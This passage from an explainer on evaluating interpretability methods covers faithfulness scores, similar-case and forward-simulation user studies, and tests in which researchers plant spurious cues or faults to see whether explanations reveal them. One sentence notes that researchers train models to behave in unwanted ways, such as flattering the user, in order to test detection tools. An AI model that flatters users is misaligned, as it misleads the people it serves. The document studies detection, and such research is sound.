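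SURF ranked the explanations correctly, but this was partly by design. It adds up the concepts the way the network's last layer adds up its inputs, so the perfect explanation was bound to get a perfect score. The failures of the earlier measures are more informative, because a measure that cannot distinguish random importances from real ones is clearly inadequate.

Kumar and Ahuja then compared seven methods that find concepts without human labels, allowing each five concepts per class. They measured how much probability the reconstruction assigned to the wrong classes, from 0 (a perfect match with the model) to 1 (no match). Sparse autoencoders did best, at 0.195, and the other methods ranged from 0.384 to 0.932. One of those other methods reproduced the model's top choice 98.9% of the time but had an error of 0.628, so checking only the top choice would have made it look almost perfect.

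They conclude that none of the seven is faithful, which may be too strict for some purposes. When the model estimated people's ages, the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction differed from the model's estimate by 3.67 years on average, which might be good enough for a rough explanation. SURF also works only for the network's last layer, where the model only does addition.

A faithful concept may still mean nothing to a person. *FaCT* (2025) presents a network whose outputs are exact sums of contributions from its concepts, but the paper acknowledges that this does not make the concepts interpretable. It measures whether the images that activate a concept have something in common by comparing their internal features in DINOv2, a separate vision network. This is quick and needs no labels, but it replaces human judgements of similarity with another model's, so researchers still have to ask people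 whether they can see what the images share.

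## Can people identify similar cases with the explanation?

In the similar-case test, researchers show people an explanation of one case and ask which of several new cases belong with it. The test uses people's ability to recognize examples of a concept they can't easily define. Most people can pick the sandwiches out of a buffet, for example, but would struggle to define a sandwich. To mark the answers, researchers need to know which cases belong together but not what they have in common, so they can run the test on a concept that nobody can define.

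*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) tests experimentally whether people can interpret part of a network, because natural categories are hard to define. It measures how often people choose the right image. Paulo and Belrose (2025) make a similar argument about language models in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. They question the assumption that an interpretable feature must have a meaning that fits in a sentence, and consider it enough that people can tell the texts that activate the feature from the texts that don't.

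### Similar by whose standard?

Researchers still have to decide whether "similar" means similar to the model or similar to a human expert. *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) describes a classifier that compares a new photograph with stored ones and chooses the most common label among the 20 most similar. It labelled a photograph of an ibex, a kind of wild goat, "parachute" because the ibex stood against clouds and blue sky. A zoologist would group the photograph with those of other ibexes, whatever the background.

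If the answer key comes from the model, the test measures whether the explanation shows people how the model groups cases. Researchers might count two photographs as similar if the model gives them the same output, if both strongly activate the same part of the network, or if its internal descriptions of them are close together. These criteria can give different results. For example, two railway photographs might both get the output "dangerous", one because of a person and the other because of an embankment.

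If the key comes from experts, the test measures whether the explanation teaches people the experts' concept. As with the rocks, the explanation could do that while misrepresenting the model. The key is also harder to get when experts disagree, as train drivers do.

An answer key based on how similar the pictures look is easy to make, but people can match similar pictures without any explanation. Visual similarity is more useful for selecting the incorrect options to include in the test, so that people can't rule them out at a glance.

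Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people judge if an AI's label is correct. Participants saw a photograph, the AI's label and, in most versions, up to five similar training images, and decided whether the label was correct. After exclusions, the study of everyday images had 354 participants and the study of birds had 355. Explanations that marked matching patches in the images helped people reject wrong labels more accurately than the other explanations tested. Although the experiment used similar images, it didn't test whether people could identify similar cases with the explanation, because someone who recognizes an ibex can reject the label "parachute" without understanding why the model chose it.

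### How to run the test

The procedure below combines precautions from several of the experiments described later in this section.

1. Choose the standard of similarity and write it down before collecting any answers. For the railway photograph, it might be "photographs that strongly activate the same feature of the network".
2. Find new cases that meet the standard and that do not appear in the explanation. Include cases for which the model's grouping differs from the obvious human one. Otherwise, people can succeed by using the concept they already had.
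3. Choose wrong options that look as much like the explained case as the right ones do. If the original shows a person by the tracks at dusk, a wrong option could show someone at dusk whom the model treats differently.
4. Assign people at random to see the explanation, no explanation or an uninformative one, such as a heatmap made without the model. The uninformative version shows whether people do better just because they have something extra to look at.
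5. Do not show explanations of the test cases themselves. An explanation can give away the answer without helping anyone understand it.
6. Compare each group's accuracy with the level expected from guessing, which is 50% with two options and 20% with five, and then compare the groups with each other.

Matching appearance is the hardest step. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an experiment that used two copies of the same photograph, each with a square covering a different part. People had to choose which copy would activate a given part of the network more strongly, and the photograph's general subject and colours could not help them because both copies shared these. However, the model may respond to the square itself, which is also a problem for faithfulness scores based on removal.

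### An invented example

Suppose that people choose between two railway photographs. They pick the right one 70% of the time with the explanation and 61% with an uninformative one, and each group gives 400 answers. The gain is 9 percentage points. If all the answers were independent, the usual 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{400} + \frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{400}} \approx 0.066$$

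The gain is therefore 9 points, though the data are compatible with anything from about 2.4 to 15.6 points. Comparing the 70% only with guessing would have given a gain of 20 points, but more than half of that would have come from something other than the explanation's content, such as what people already knew about railways.

The real uncertainty is larger, because answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who misunderstands the task will get many questions wrong. A common correction multiplies the variance by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of answers per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between answers from the same person. With 20 answers each and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95. The 400 answers then contain about as much information as 205 independent ones, and the margin grows to about 9.2 points, so the explanation might not have helped at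 all.

Recruiting more people is therefore better than asking each person more questions. Using more photographs is likewise better than collecting more answers about each one, since 400 answers about ten photographs would show little about how people would do with other photographs.

### Choosing the match a model prefers

Plummer, Vasileva and colleagues (2019), in *Why do These Match?*, ran an experiment very close to this design. They studied models that score how well two images match. One model predicted whether items of clothing went together, and the other whether two photographs showed the same type of animal. In each question, people saw image A and guessed whether the model scored B or C as the better match.

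The team's own explanations combined a heatmap with an attribute, such as "golden" for a necklace that matches a ring. The team chose each attribute for its importance to the match, so it was often not the most obvious one in the image. A separate group saw each of the seven versions of the task, and people who saw an explanation also said whether it had helped. All figures in the table are percentages.

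| Explanation shown | Clothes: correct | Clothes: felt helped | Animals: correct | Animals: felt helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | n/a | 42.0 | n/a |
| Random heatmap | 66.0 | 20.0 | 50.0 | 18.2 |
| Real heatmap | 56.7 | 100.0 | 53.8 | 87.5 |
| Most obvious attribute | 62.5 | 66.7 | 53.1 | 69.2 |
| Attribute chosen for the match | 68.9 | 66.7 | 61.3 | 87.5 |
| Random heatmap and chosen attribute | 65.8 | 75.0 | 59.2 | 66.7 |
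| Real heatmap and chosen attribute | 70.0 | 55.6 | 52.5 | 62.5 |

The study by Plummer and colleagues is too small to support their conclusion that their explanations improve people's understanding of the models. It had 59 participants, eight or nine per version, who each answered ten questions. With about 84 answers per version, two versions would have to differ by roughly 15 points before the difference was unlikely to be luck, and by more because the answers aren't independent. For clothes, people shown the chosen attribute scored 2.9 points higher than people shown no explanation. For animals, they scored 19.3 points higher, but the people shown no explanation had done worse than guessing, which may itself have been bad luck.

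Everyone who saw real heatmaps for clothes said the heatmaps helped, yet this group had the lowest accuracy of the seven groups. With so few people, the low accuracy may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the heatmaps improved it.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Forward simulation can also test whether people can identify similar cases. If a model sorts photographs into two classes, people who predict its output for a new photograph are deciding which group it belongs to by the model's standard. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues ran a large experiment of this kind, collecting data from 1,150 people and analysing the answers of the 723 who passed their checks.

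Each person saw five training photographs with the model's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new test photographs, and repeated this twice with other photographs. One group saw no explanations, and six groups saw heatmaps from different methods beside the training photographs. Another group saw uninformative heatmaps that marked visually striking areas without using the model. Nobody saw explanations for the test photographs, but people could look back at the training examples.

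Each of the three tasks had its own participants. The first used a model that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. The model was wrong in half the photographs, so people who only recognized the animal would have done no better than guessing. The second used leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. The third used kit foxes and red foxes, which the model often confused, and it was again wrong in half the photographs. The table shows the average percentage of correct predictions over the three rounds.

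| Explanation shown in training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6 | 75.2 | 59.9 |
| Uninformative heatmap | 58.6 | 76.7 | 56.1 |
| Plain gradients | 65.6 | 84.8 | 60.0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1 | 83.4 | 58.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0 | 85.0 | 55.6 |
| GradCAM | 82.5 | 82.6 | 53.7 |
| Occlusion | 74.9 | 82.6 | 55.4 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 | 79.6 | 56.7 |

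Colin and colleagues score each method by dividing accuracy with its explanations by accuracy without explanations. GradCAM's score for huskies and wolves is 82.5/61.6, or 1.34. GradCAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad were significantly better than no explanation on that task, while plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were significantly better on the leaves task. No method helped with the foxes. GradCAM had the best result with huskies and wolves but the worst with foxes, so a good result on one task does not reliably predict a good result on another.

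Colin and colleagues take the results for uninformative heatmaps as a sign that a wrong explanation is worse than none. The evidence for this is weak because accuracy with these heatmaps was 3 to 4 points lower than without any explanation on two tasks but 1.5 points higher on the third, and each group had only about 30 people.

They also looked at why the heatmaps helped on some tasks and not others. Faithfulness, measured by deletion, did not predict which methods were useful, and some of the least useful methods had the best faithfulness scores. The visual similarity between the highlighted parts of the two classes was a better predictor. If a heatmap highlights the ears of both foxes, people learn where to look but not what about the ears matters. This explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, anything else that made the foxes difficult could have produced the same pattern.

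Concept-based explanations should do better if people need to know what the model detects as well as where. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used the same design to test three such methods with 465 people. Its own method finds the internal features behind a decision, then blurs parts of the image until a feature switches off, to find the part that activated it.

| Explanation shown in training | Husky or wolf | Otter or beaver | Kit fox or red fox |
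|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2 | 89.0 | 85.7 |
| VisionLogic | 85.3 | 98.1 | 83.8 |

For huskies and wolves, people did significantly better with VisionLogic than in every other condition. They scored 68.7% with ACE and 60.5% with CRAFT, two established concept-based methods. For otters and beavers, Geng and colleagues report that VisionLogic was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT, but not significantly better than no explanation. For the foxes, none of the methods improved on no explanation. This is some evidence against the idea that people failed on foxes only because heatmaps don't show what the model detects. But people without an explanation already scored 86%, compared with 60% in the earlier study, so there was less room for improvement. Since these scores differ so much for the same pair of animals, each study needs its own control group.

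### Finding out what a unit responds to

Researchers can run the test on much smaller parts of a model, such as a single unit. A unit is a component of a neural network that becomes more active for some inputs than for others. Researchers often explain a unit by showing images that activate it strongly. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether such images help people choose which of two new photographs also activates the unit.

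The first experiment had ten participants. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as the explanation and 82% of the time with synthetic images, which a program generates to activate the unit as strongly as possible. Without either, they were right close to 50% of the time. In a second experiment with 23 people, experts did no better than lay people. Accuracy was much lower with a single example than with a set of nine, at 73% for a photograph and 65% for a synthetic image.

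These results come from the easiest conditions, since one of the new photographs activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the test to 767 units in nine models. People given photographs as the explanation were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, and larger models trained on more data were no easier to understand.

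They then made the choice harder for two of the models by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones from slightly further inside the range of the unit's responses, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy fell sharply when the explanation consisted of photographs, and almost to the level of guessing when it consisted of synthetic images. Most people had apparently learned to recognize only the images the unit responds to most strongly. Most cases in ordinary data are not extreme, so a similar-case test that uses only extreme examples will make an explanation look more useful than it is.

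In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found another reason to distrust high scores. They repeated the two-photograph test for two of the nine models but replaced the strongly activating examples with ones from the middle of the range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. People should have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. The screen also showed images that the unit responded to weakly, so people could rule out the new photograph that resembled those.

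This affects comparisons between models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. But ViT-B/32 scored about 26 points above its new baseline, and ResNet-50 about 23 points above its own. This reversal is not certain, because the uncertainty in the two baselines alone is about 3 points. It is much clearer that the baselines differ, so comparing models by subtracting 50% from every score is unfair.

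Whether elimination is cheating is also debatable, because knowing what a unit ignores is part of knowing what it does, and near misses are supposed to teach that. But to find out how much the strongly activating images help, researchers have to measure how well people do without them.

### Pointing and describing

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* also replaces the two-photograph choice with tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. The paper explains features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, because single units often respond to a mixture of unrelated patterns. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*.

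In the pointing task, people see nine photographs that activate a feature, with heatmaps showing where, and a synthetic image. They then click on the place in a new photograph where they expect the feature to respond. The researchers look up the heatmap's value at that point. If $p$ is the share of pixels with a value no higher than this, and $p_\mu$ is the same share for the heatmap's average value, the score is

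$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature responds only to a small part of the photograph, so that 80% of the pixels are at or below the average. A click at the 95th percentile scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.20 = 0.875. A pixel of average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as the level of chance. But a person who clicked at random on this photograph would average 0.35, because most of the pixels are below average. A group that clicked without an explanation would give a safer baseline.

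In the describing task, people write down what they think the feature represents. Software then measures how well the description fits the images and how closely different people's descriptions agree. The study covered six vision models and about 13,400 answers from 377 people. On a scale of 0 to 100, the typical pointing score was 86 for the larger of two models trained on labelled images and 71 to 80 for four foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The foundation models also did worse on the describing task than the larger label-trained model. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, a foundation model that had the lowest pointing score.

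The pointing task scores clicks against a heatmap, which could be wrong about where the feature responds. The researchers checked this by scoring the same clicks against a second type of heatmap, and the models ranked in broadly the same order.

Models whose broad groupings of objects resembled people's also tended to have features that people understood better. The correlation with the pointing score was 0.84, though over only six models. *Does human-alignment benefit interpretability?* supports this with an experiment comparing DINOv2 with a version adjusted to match human judgements of similarity. People found the adjusted version's features significantly easier to interpret. A high score on a similar-case test may therefore occur because the model already groups things as people do, so researchers comparing explanations should use the same model for all of them.

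### Odd one out among texts

Paulo and Belrose adapted the odd-one-out task to language models. They show five short texts, four of which activate the same feature, and ask which one doesn't belong. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 56 features of a small language model, people chose correctly 65% of the time on average, and 78% when the texts activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven.

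The participants were the researchers themselves, who knew how the test worked and had a good idea of what such features look like. Language models that took the same test did well or badly on many of the same features. In a smaller comparison, two people's scores for 40 features had a correlation of 0.87, so the difficulty was not specific to one person.

The odd text was also often easy to spot. Paulo and Belrose picked it from texts that activated other features, without matching it to the other four in topic or style. They highlighted the words that activated the feature in those four texts, and random words in the odd one. Participants could sometimes have found the odd text just by noticing that its highlights made no sense.

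*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the same five-item test on 141 features of a model that predicts protein structure. Each feature got between 24 and 54 trials and counts as interpretable if the odd item is found at least half the time. If a feature only has to score significantly above chance, 61 pass. The stricter threshold makes sense because, at a 5% significance level, about seven features would pass the weaker test by luck even if none were interpretable. A score slightly above chance is also not much use to someone who wants to know what a feature does.

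The choice of features can matter as much as the threshold. An earlier comparison in the same project found no difference between features that were stable across training runs and features that were not. Both groups came from features that were active very often, and hardly any of those were interpretable.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in 1972 that similarity explains very little, because any two things are similar in some respect. A photograph of a person beside a railway track resembles one of a person beside a river, one of an empty track, and one taken with the same camera. Goodman also argued that the word "similar" adds nothing once somebody says which respect matters, as in "Both photographs show a person within two metres of a track". If this is right, asking people which photographs are similar is either meaningless or an indirect way of asking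 about a rule.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for similarity*, agree that similarity is useful only if one can specify the respects in which things are similar. But they argue that people don't need to know these respects in advance, because comparing things helps determine them. Viewers of the railway snippets, for example, compare them and notice what stays the same. An explanation made of examples works in this way, and a similar-case test measures whether people have found the right respect.

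The researchers avoid the charge of vagueness by choosing a standard before they start. When they use the model as the standard, they can calculate similarity as a number. Hahn et al. (2003) recommend this kind of answer to critics like Goodman: explicit measures of similarity that successfully predict what people do. The word "similar" is also not superfluous, because researchers can compute the number without being able to say which respects it depends on. In Plummer and colleagues' study, the clothing model compared a top with trousers in a different way from a top with shoes, and the researchers could score people's answers without putting the difference into words.

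Goodman's point still limits what researchers can conclude. If they tell participants only to choose "the most similar photograph", someone who understood the explanation might answer wrongly because they thought the question was about scenery. It is clearer to ask which photograph the model would group with the first. *The role of similarity in categorization* defends similarity as at least a partial account of many categories, so there may be concepts that similarity does not capture. People can struggle to recognize members of such a concept from examples, even if a sentence would have explained it easily.

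### Succeeding on looks alone

People may also choose correctly because the right photograph looks like the ones in the explanation, without learning anything about the model. Matching the wrong options on appearance reduces this problem, but it can also remove the difference people need to find. If a unit responds to stripes and every option has the same stripes, no explanation could help people choose. When the concept is unknown, researchers can't be sure which parts of a photograph's appearance to match.

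Researchers can partly control for simple visual matching by adding a group that sees examples with the same scenery as the explained case, but that the model does not group with it. This group's results would show how well people do by matching appearance alone. If people who see the real explanation do no better, researchers have no evidence that it conveyed anything more. Researchers can also report results separately for test cases that look like the explanation and cases that don't, because success on cases that look different is much harder to attribute to appearance.

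### Learning a bad concept

When the model's answers count as correct, people score well by learning whatever the model has learned, including its mistakes. Colin and colleagues' participants did best with GradCAM on the model that told huskies from wolves by the background. Someone who called every animal photographed in snow a wolf would have predicted that model's answers well but misidentified the animals half the time.

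For a developer who wants to know what a model does, this is the correct way to mark the test. An explanation that hid the role of the snow would be worse, even if it taught people more about wolves. However, the mark doesn't show whether people realized that the concept was a bad one, or whether a unit matters to the model's decision. As *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) points out, explaining what activates a unit is a different task from explaining how the unit affects the output. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* partly deals with this by testing only features that contributed heavily to the model's answer for a particular photograph.

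For a doctor or train driver making decisions, the experts' standard may matter more than agreement with the model. When both standards are available, researchers can score the same answers against each. In the husky study, they could compare each prediction with the model's output and with the actual animal. A participant who matched the model on photographs it got wrong must have learned something about the model or made a lucky guess, because recognizing the animal would have led to the other answer.

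## Can the explanation reveal an error planted on purpose?

People can learn to predict a model's answers without noticing that the model is doing something wrong, as may have happened with the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background. In an induced-error test, researchers put a known fault into the data, the model or the explanation and see whether people or software can find it. This is like testing a proofreader by adding ten misspellings to a manuscript and counting how many the proofreader catches, which works even if nobody knows how many errors the manuscript already had.

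The method works on real photographs, patient records and texts. Researchers don't know all the reasons behind a model's decisions on such data, but they know a small part of them, the fault they planted, and can score explanations against it.

### Where to put the fault

Suppose a researcher adds a small yellow logo to the corner of every training photograph labelled "dangerous". A model can then learn to recognize dangerous scenes by this spurious cue. If people who see heatmaps notice that the model relies on the logo, the heatmaps have shown them at least one of the actual reasons for its predictions.

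The researcher could instead relabel 300 photographs of empty track as "dangerous". An explanation that shows which training photographs most influenced a decision might help people find the wrong labels. It would then be useful for cleaning up the data, but finding those labels would reveal less about how the model decides, because a model can learn to ignore a few wrong labels.

To plant a fault in a model, researchers usually train it to behave in an unwanted way, such as flattering the user. Investigators then try to identify the behaviour. If they succeed, their tools can reveal it, but they may not have needed an explanation, since some behaviours are obvious from a model's ordinary answers. Researchers can also simulate a flawed model, as in the railway experiments in the next section.

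To test whether people can recognize a bad explanation, a researcher can keep the data and model unchanged and replace the original explanation with a false one, such as the heatmap for a different photograph. If people don't notice the swap, their confidence in an explanation is poor evidence that it is right. If they do notice, the original explanations could still be wrong, because the researcher knows only that the replacements are false.

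### Checking that the fault took hold

As with the backgrounds in the dog-and-bird benchmark, the logo's presence in the data does not show that the model uses it. If the model ignores the logo, a heatmap that leaves it out and a participant who reports no fault are both correct, but the researcher would count them as failures.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, use a simple check. They take images that the model does not assign to the class that goes with the cue, add the cue, and count how many images switch to that class:

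$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the class the model chooses for image $x$, $x + c$ is that image with the cue added, and $j$ is the class that goes with the cue. If a model classifies 200 photographs as "safe", and adding the logo changes 180 of them to "dangerous", the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues treat a model as faulty only if its score is above 0.85, and as clean only if its score is below 0.1 for every cue and class they tested.

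Clean models are essential, because otherwise someone who calls every model faulty would get a perfect score. The clean model should have the same design as the faulty one, and people should judge it on photographs that also contain the logo, so that they can't tell which model is faulty just by seeing the logo. The researcher can produce such a model by putting the logo on equal shares of the dangerous and safe training photographs, which makes it useless as a cue, but should still check the spurious score.

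Researchers then randomly assign people to see either the model's answers with explanations or the answers alone. They show everyone a mixture of faulty and clean models, and ask whether anything is wrong with each one and, if so, what. Asking what is wrong matters because people can flag a faulty model for the wrong reason, such as distrusting the logo model because its heatmaps look blurry. Ideally, researchers also decide in advance what counts as naming the fault, and have someone mark the responses without knowing which group they came from.

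### More suspicious, or better at telling models apart?

Suppose people judge 100 faulty and 100 clean railway models. Without explanations, they flag 60% of the faulty models and 30% of the clean ones. With explanations, those figures rise to 70% and 40%. A researcher who looked only at the faulty models would report that explanations improved detection by 10 percentage points, but false alarms (flags on clean models) also rose by 10 points.

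Psychologists distinguish suspicion from the ability to tell two things apart with a measure called sensitivity, or $d'$. It assumes that every model gives the viewer some amount of evidence of a fault. The amount varies from model to model along a bell curve, and faulty models give more evidence on average. The viewer flags a model when the evidence passes a personal threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for faulty and clean models, measured in standard deviations:

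$$d' = z(\text{hits}) - z(\text{false alarms})$$

Hits are the share of faulty models flagged, and $z$ converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. The two groups in the example have the same sensitivity:

$$\text{with explanations: } z(0.70) - z(0.40) = 0.524 - (-0.253) \approx 0.78$$

$$\text{without explanations: } z(0.60) - z(0.30) = 0.253 - (-0.524) \approx 0.78$$

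The explanations lowered people's threshold for flagging a model but made them no better at telling faulty models from clean ones. If the hit rate had risen to 70% while the false-alarm rate stayed at 30%, sensitivity would have risen to 1.05.

Subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate would lead to the same conclusion here, because the difference is 30 points in both groups. But equal differences don't always mean equal sensitivity. Hits of 95% and false alarms of 65% are also 30 points apart, but they give a sensitivity of 1.26.

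The false alarms would matter even more if most models were clean. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models are faulty. Without explanations, people would flag 30 faulty models and 285 clean ones. With explanations, they would flag 35 faulty models and 380 clean ones, so they would find five more faults but raise 95 more false alarms. This might be worthwhile if a missed fault could kill someone. But the railway operator could probably get much the same result more cheaply by telling its staff to be more suspicious.

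A study of this size could easily miss a modest improvement. With 100 independent judgements of faulty models and 100 of clean ones, each estimate of sensitivity has a 95% margin of error of about 0.36. The two groups would have to differ by about 0.5 for the difference to be statistically significant, so finding no significant change is weak evidence that explanations don't help.

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan and Marusich, 2020) found a pattern like the one in the example, but with natural errors. On real datasets, people could partly tell correct AI predictions from incorrect ones, and adding an explanation did not significantly change how well they did so.

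### Finding a cue that nobody mentioned

Adebayo and colleagues wanted to know whether explanations help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They imagined an engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the model relies on a tag that one hospital puts on its images.

They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and used three cues: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They paired each cue with one class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared on images of children who had not reached puberty. They compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity, treating scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. The table shows the results for the tag in hand X-rays.

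| What they compared | Plain gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model's heatmap of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model's heatmap of a tagged image, and the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and clean models' heatmaps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the model relied on it. But they also highlighted it considerably when the model did not, so an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could easily reject a clean model. Guided Backpropagation had the highest scores for both models. It also failed the 2018 test with random weights, and a method that mostly traces edges would highlight a sharp-edged tag in almost any model.

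An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps of such images would not reveal the problem. They are probably right, although their scores don't clearly support this. With three of the four methods, the two models' heatmaps were only weakly similar by the researchers' own standard. But two models trained separately can produce different heatmaps without either being faulty, and an engineer with only one model can't make the comparison.

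The blurred background was much harder to find. Across the three datasets, the similarity between the heatmaps and the blurred area was only 0.13 to 0.35, even though the researchers knew what they were looking for.

The researchers also tested TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model's score for a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it seemed less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps. But the scores for ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, did not differ detectably between faulty and clean models. TCAV therefore would not reveal the influence of a hospital tag to someone who never thought to test for it. A method that ranks training images by their influence has a similar limitation, because the user has to start with an image that contains the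 tag.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to judge dog-breed classifiers. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of two groups about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not told: clean model | Not told: faulty model | Told: clean model | Told: faulty model |
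|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV results gave the faulty model a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective when people did not know about the cues.

That conclusion depends on counting a rating of 3 as a failure to reject the model. The results are a little better when judged by whether people could tell the models apart. Among people who had not been warned, those who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty model one point below the clean one, while those without an explanation rated the two equally. People who saw influential training images rated both models one point lower than people without an explanation did, as one would expect if the images had only made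 them more suspicious. But medians on a five-point scale are crude. People who were told about the cues and saw no explanation even preferred the faulty model, so a difference of one point may not mean much.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more positive conclusion, that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. It also compares explanations of models that rely on a cue with explanations of models that don't, using a measure that works for every type of explanation. Its results are compatible with those of the user study, because a measure can detect a difference between two models' explanations that a person looking at only one model would miss.

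For now, explanations seem better at confirming a suspected error than at revealing an unsuspected one. An engineer who already suspects that the model relies on the hospital tag can look at heatmaps of tagged images for the class associated with the tag. It would still be sensible to compare the results with those of a clean model, given how many false alarms the heatmaps produced.

### False explanations

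People are fairly good at recognizing a false explanation when they can compare it with a genuine one. Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, showed people two sets of eight photographs, such as bedrooms and parks, and lists of up to seven concepts meant to describe what was in the first set but not the second. A program produced the genuine lists from the objects in the photographs. To get false lists, the researchers shuffled the photographs between the two sets and ran the program again. When comparing the two lists directly, the 296 participants chose the genuine one as more accurate 87% of the time. For hotel rooms and cockpits, all 100 choices went to the genuine list, but for airports and amusement parks the split was only 54 to 43.

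A forced choice like this solves the problem of general suspicion, since someone who distrusts both lists still has to pick one. But users of real systems usually see only one explanation. Widmer and colleagues also did not use an actual classifier in this experiment. Their participants could tell whether a description fitted the pictures, which is much easier than telling whether it fits what a model based its decisions on.

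Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Be Fooled*, gave people only one explanation at a time. Their 160 participants sorted photographs of buildings by architectural style (Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian). One group worked alone. The other three saw an AI's answer, which was always right, either by itself, with a correct explanation or with a false one. The false explanations cited features visible in the photograph but attributed them to the wrong style. Participants could check this by opening a description of the three styles at any time.

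Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without the AI and described each style in their own words. A language model scored the descriptions. The table shows average results as percentages.

| Support | Accuracy with support | Accuracy afterwards, alone | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 51.3 | 57.2 |
| AI's answer | 87.9 | 65.4 | 62.4 |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5 | 72.5 | 60.0 |
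| Answer and false explanation | 86.0 | 63.3 | 54.6 |

While the AI was available, people who saw false explanations did significantly worse than those who saw correct ones, and their descriptions were also significantly worse than those of people who saw only the answer. Spitzer and colleagues write that false explanations damaged people's ability to do the task alone, but the evidence for this is weaker. The 9-point gap between false and correct explanations was not statistically significant, and people who saw false explanations did about as well as those who saw none.

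Most people probably did not notice that the explanations were false, since average trust in the AI was 47.1% with false explanations and 48.8% with correct ones. However, Spitzer and colleagues measured the harm that false explanations did and did not ask people to identify them. They could turn the experiment into an induced-error test by showing each person a mixture of correct and false explanations and asking which were false.

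In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) also varied whether the AI's answer was right. They used a test to divide 136 people into experts and non-experts, and asked them to identify 12 birds. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was wrong about half the birds. Its explanation was either a written description or three similar photographs.

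The researchers collected actual explanations from the AI and sorted them by whether they matched the species it had named. If the AI named "Nashville Warbler" and the three photographs showed other species, they counted the explanation as incorrect. But the AI had chosen those photographs because the features it extracted from them were closest to those of the original image. The photographs may therefore have accurately shown which images the AI treated as similar, even though they did not support its answer.

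Mismatched photographs made people more doubtful of the AI, which helped experts in some cases. When experts were right at first and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, and 29% of the time if they did. But the experts may not have been detecting a fault in the explanation, because in 60% of the cases where both the AI's answer and the photographs were "incorrect", the photographs matched the bird that participants were trying to identify and so pointed to the right answer.

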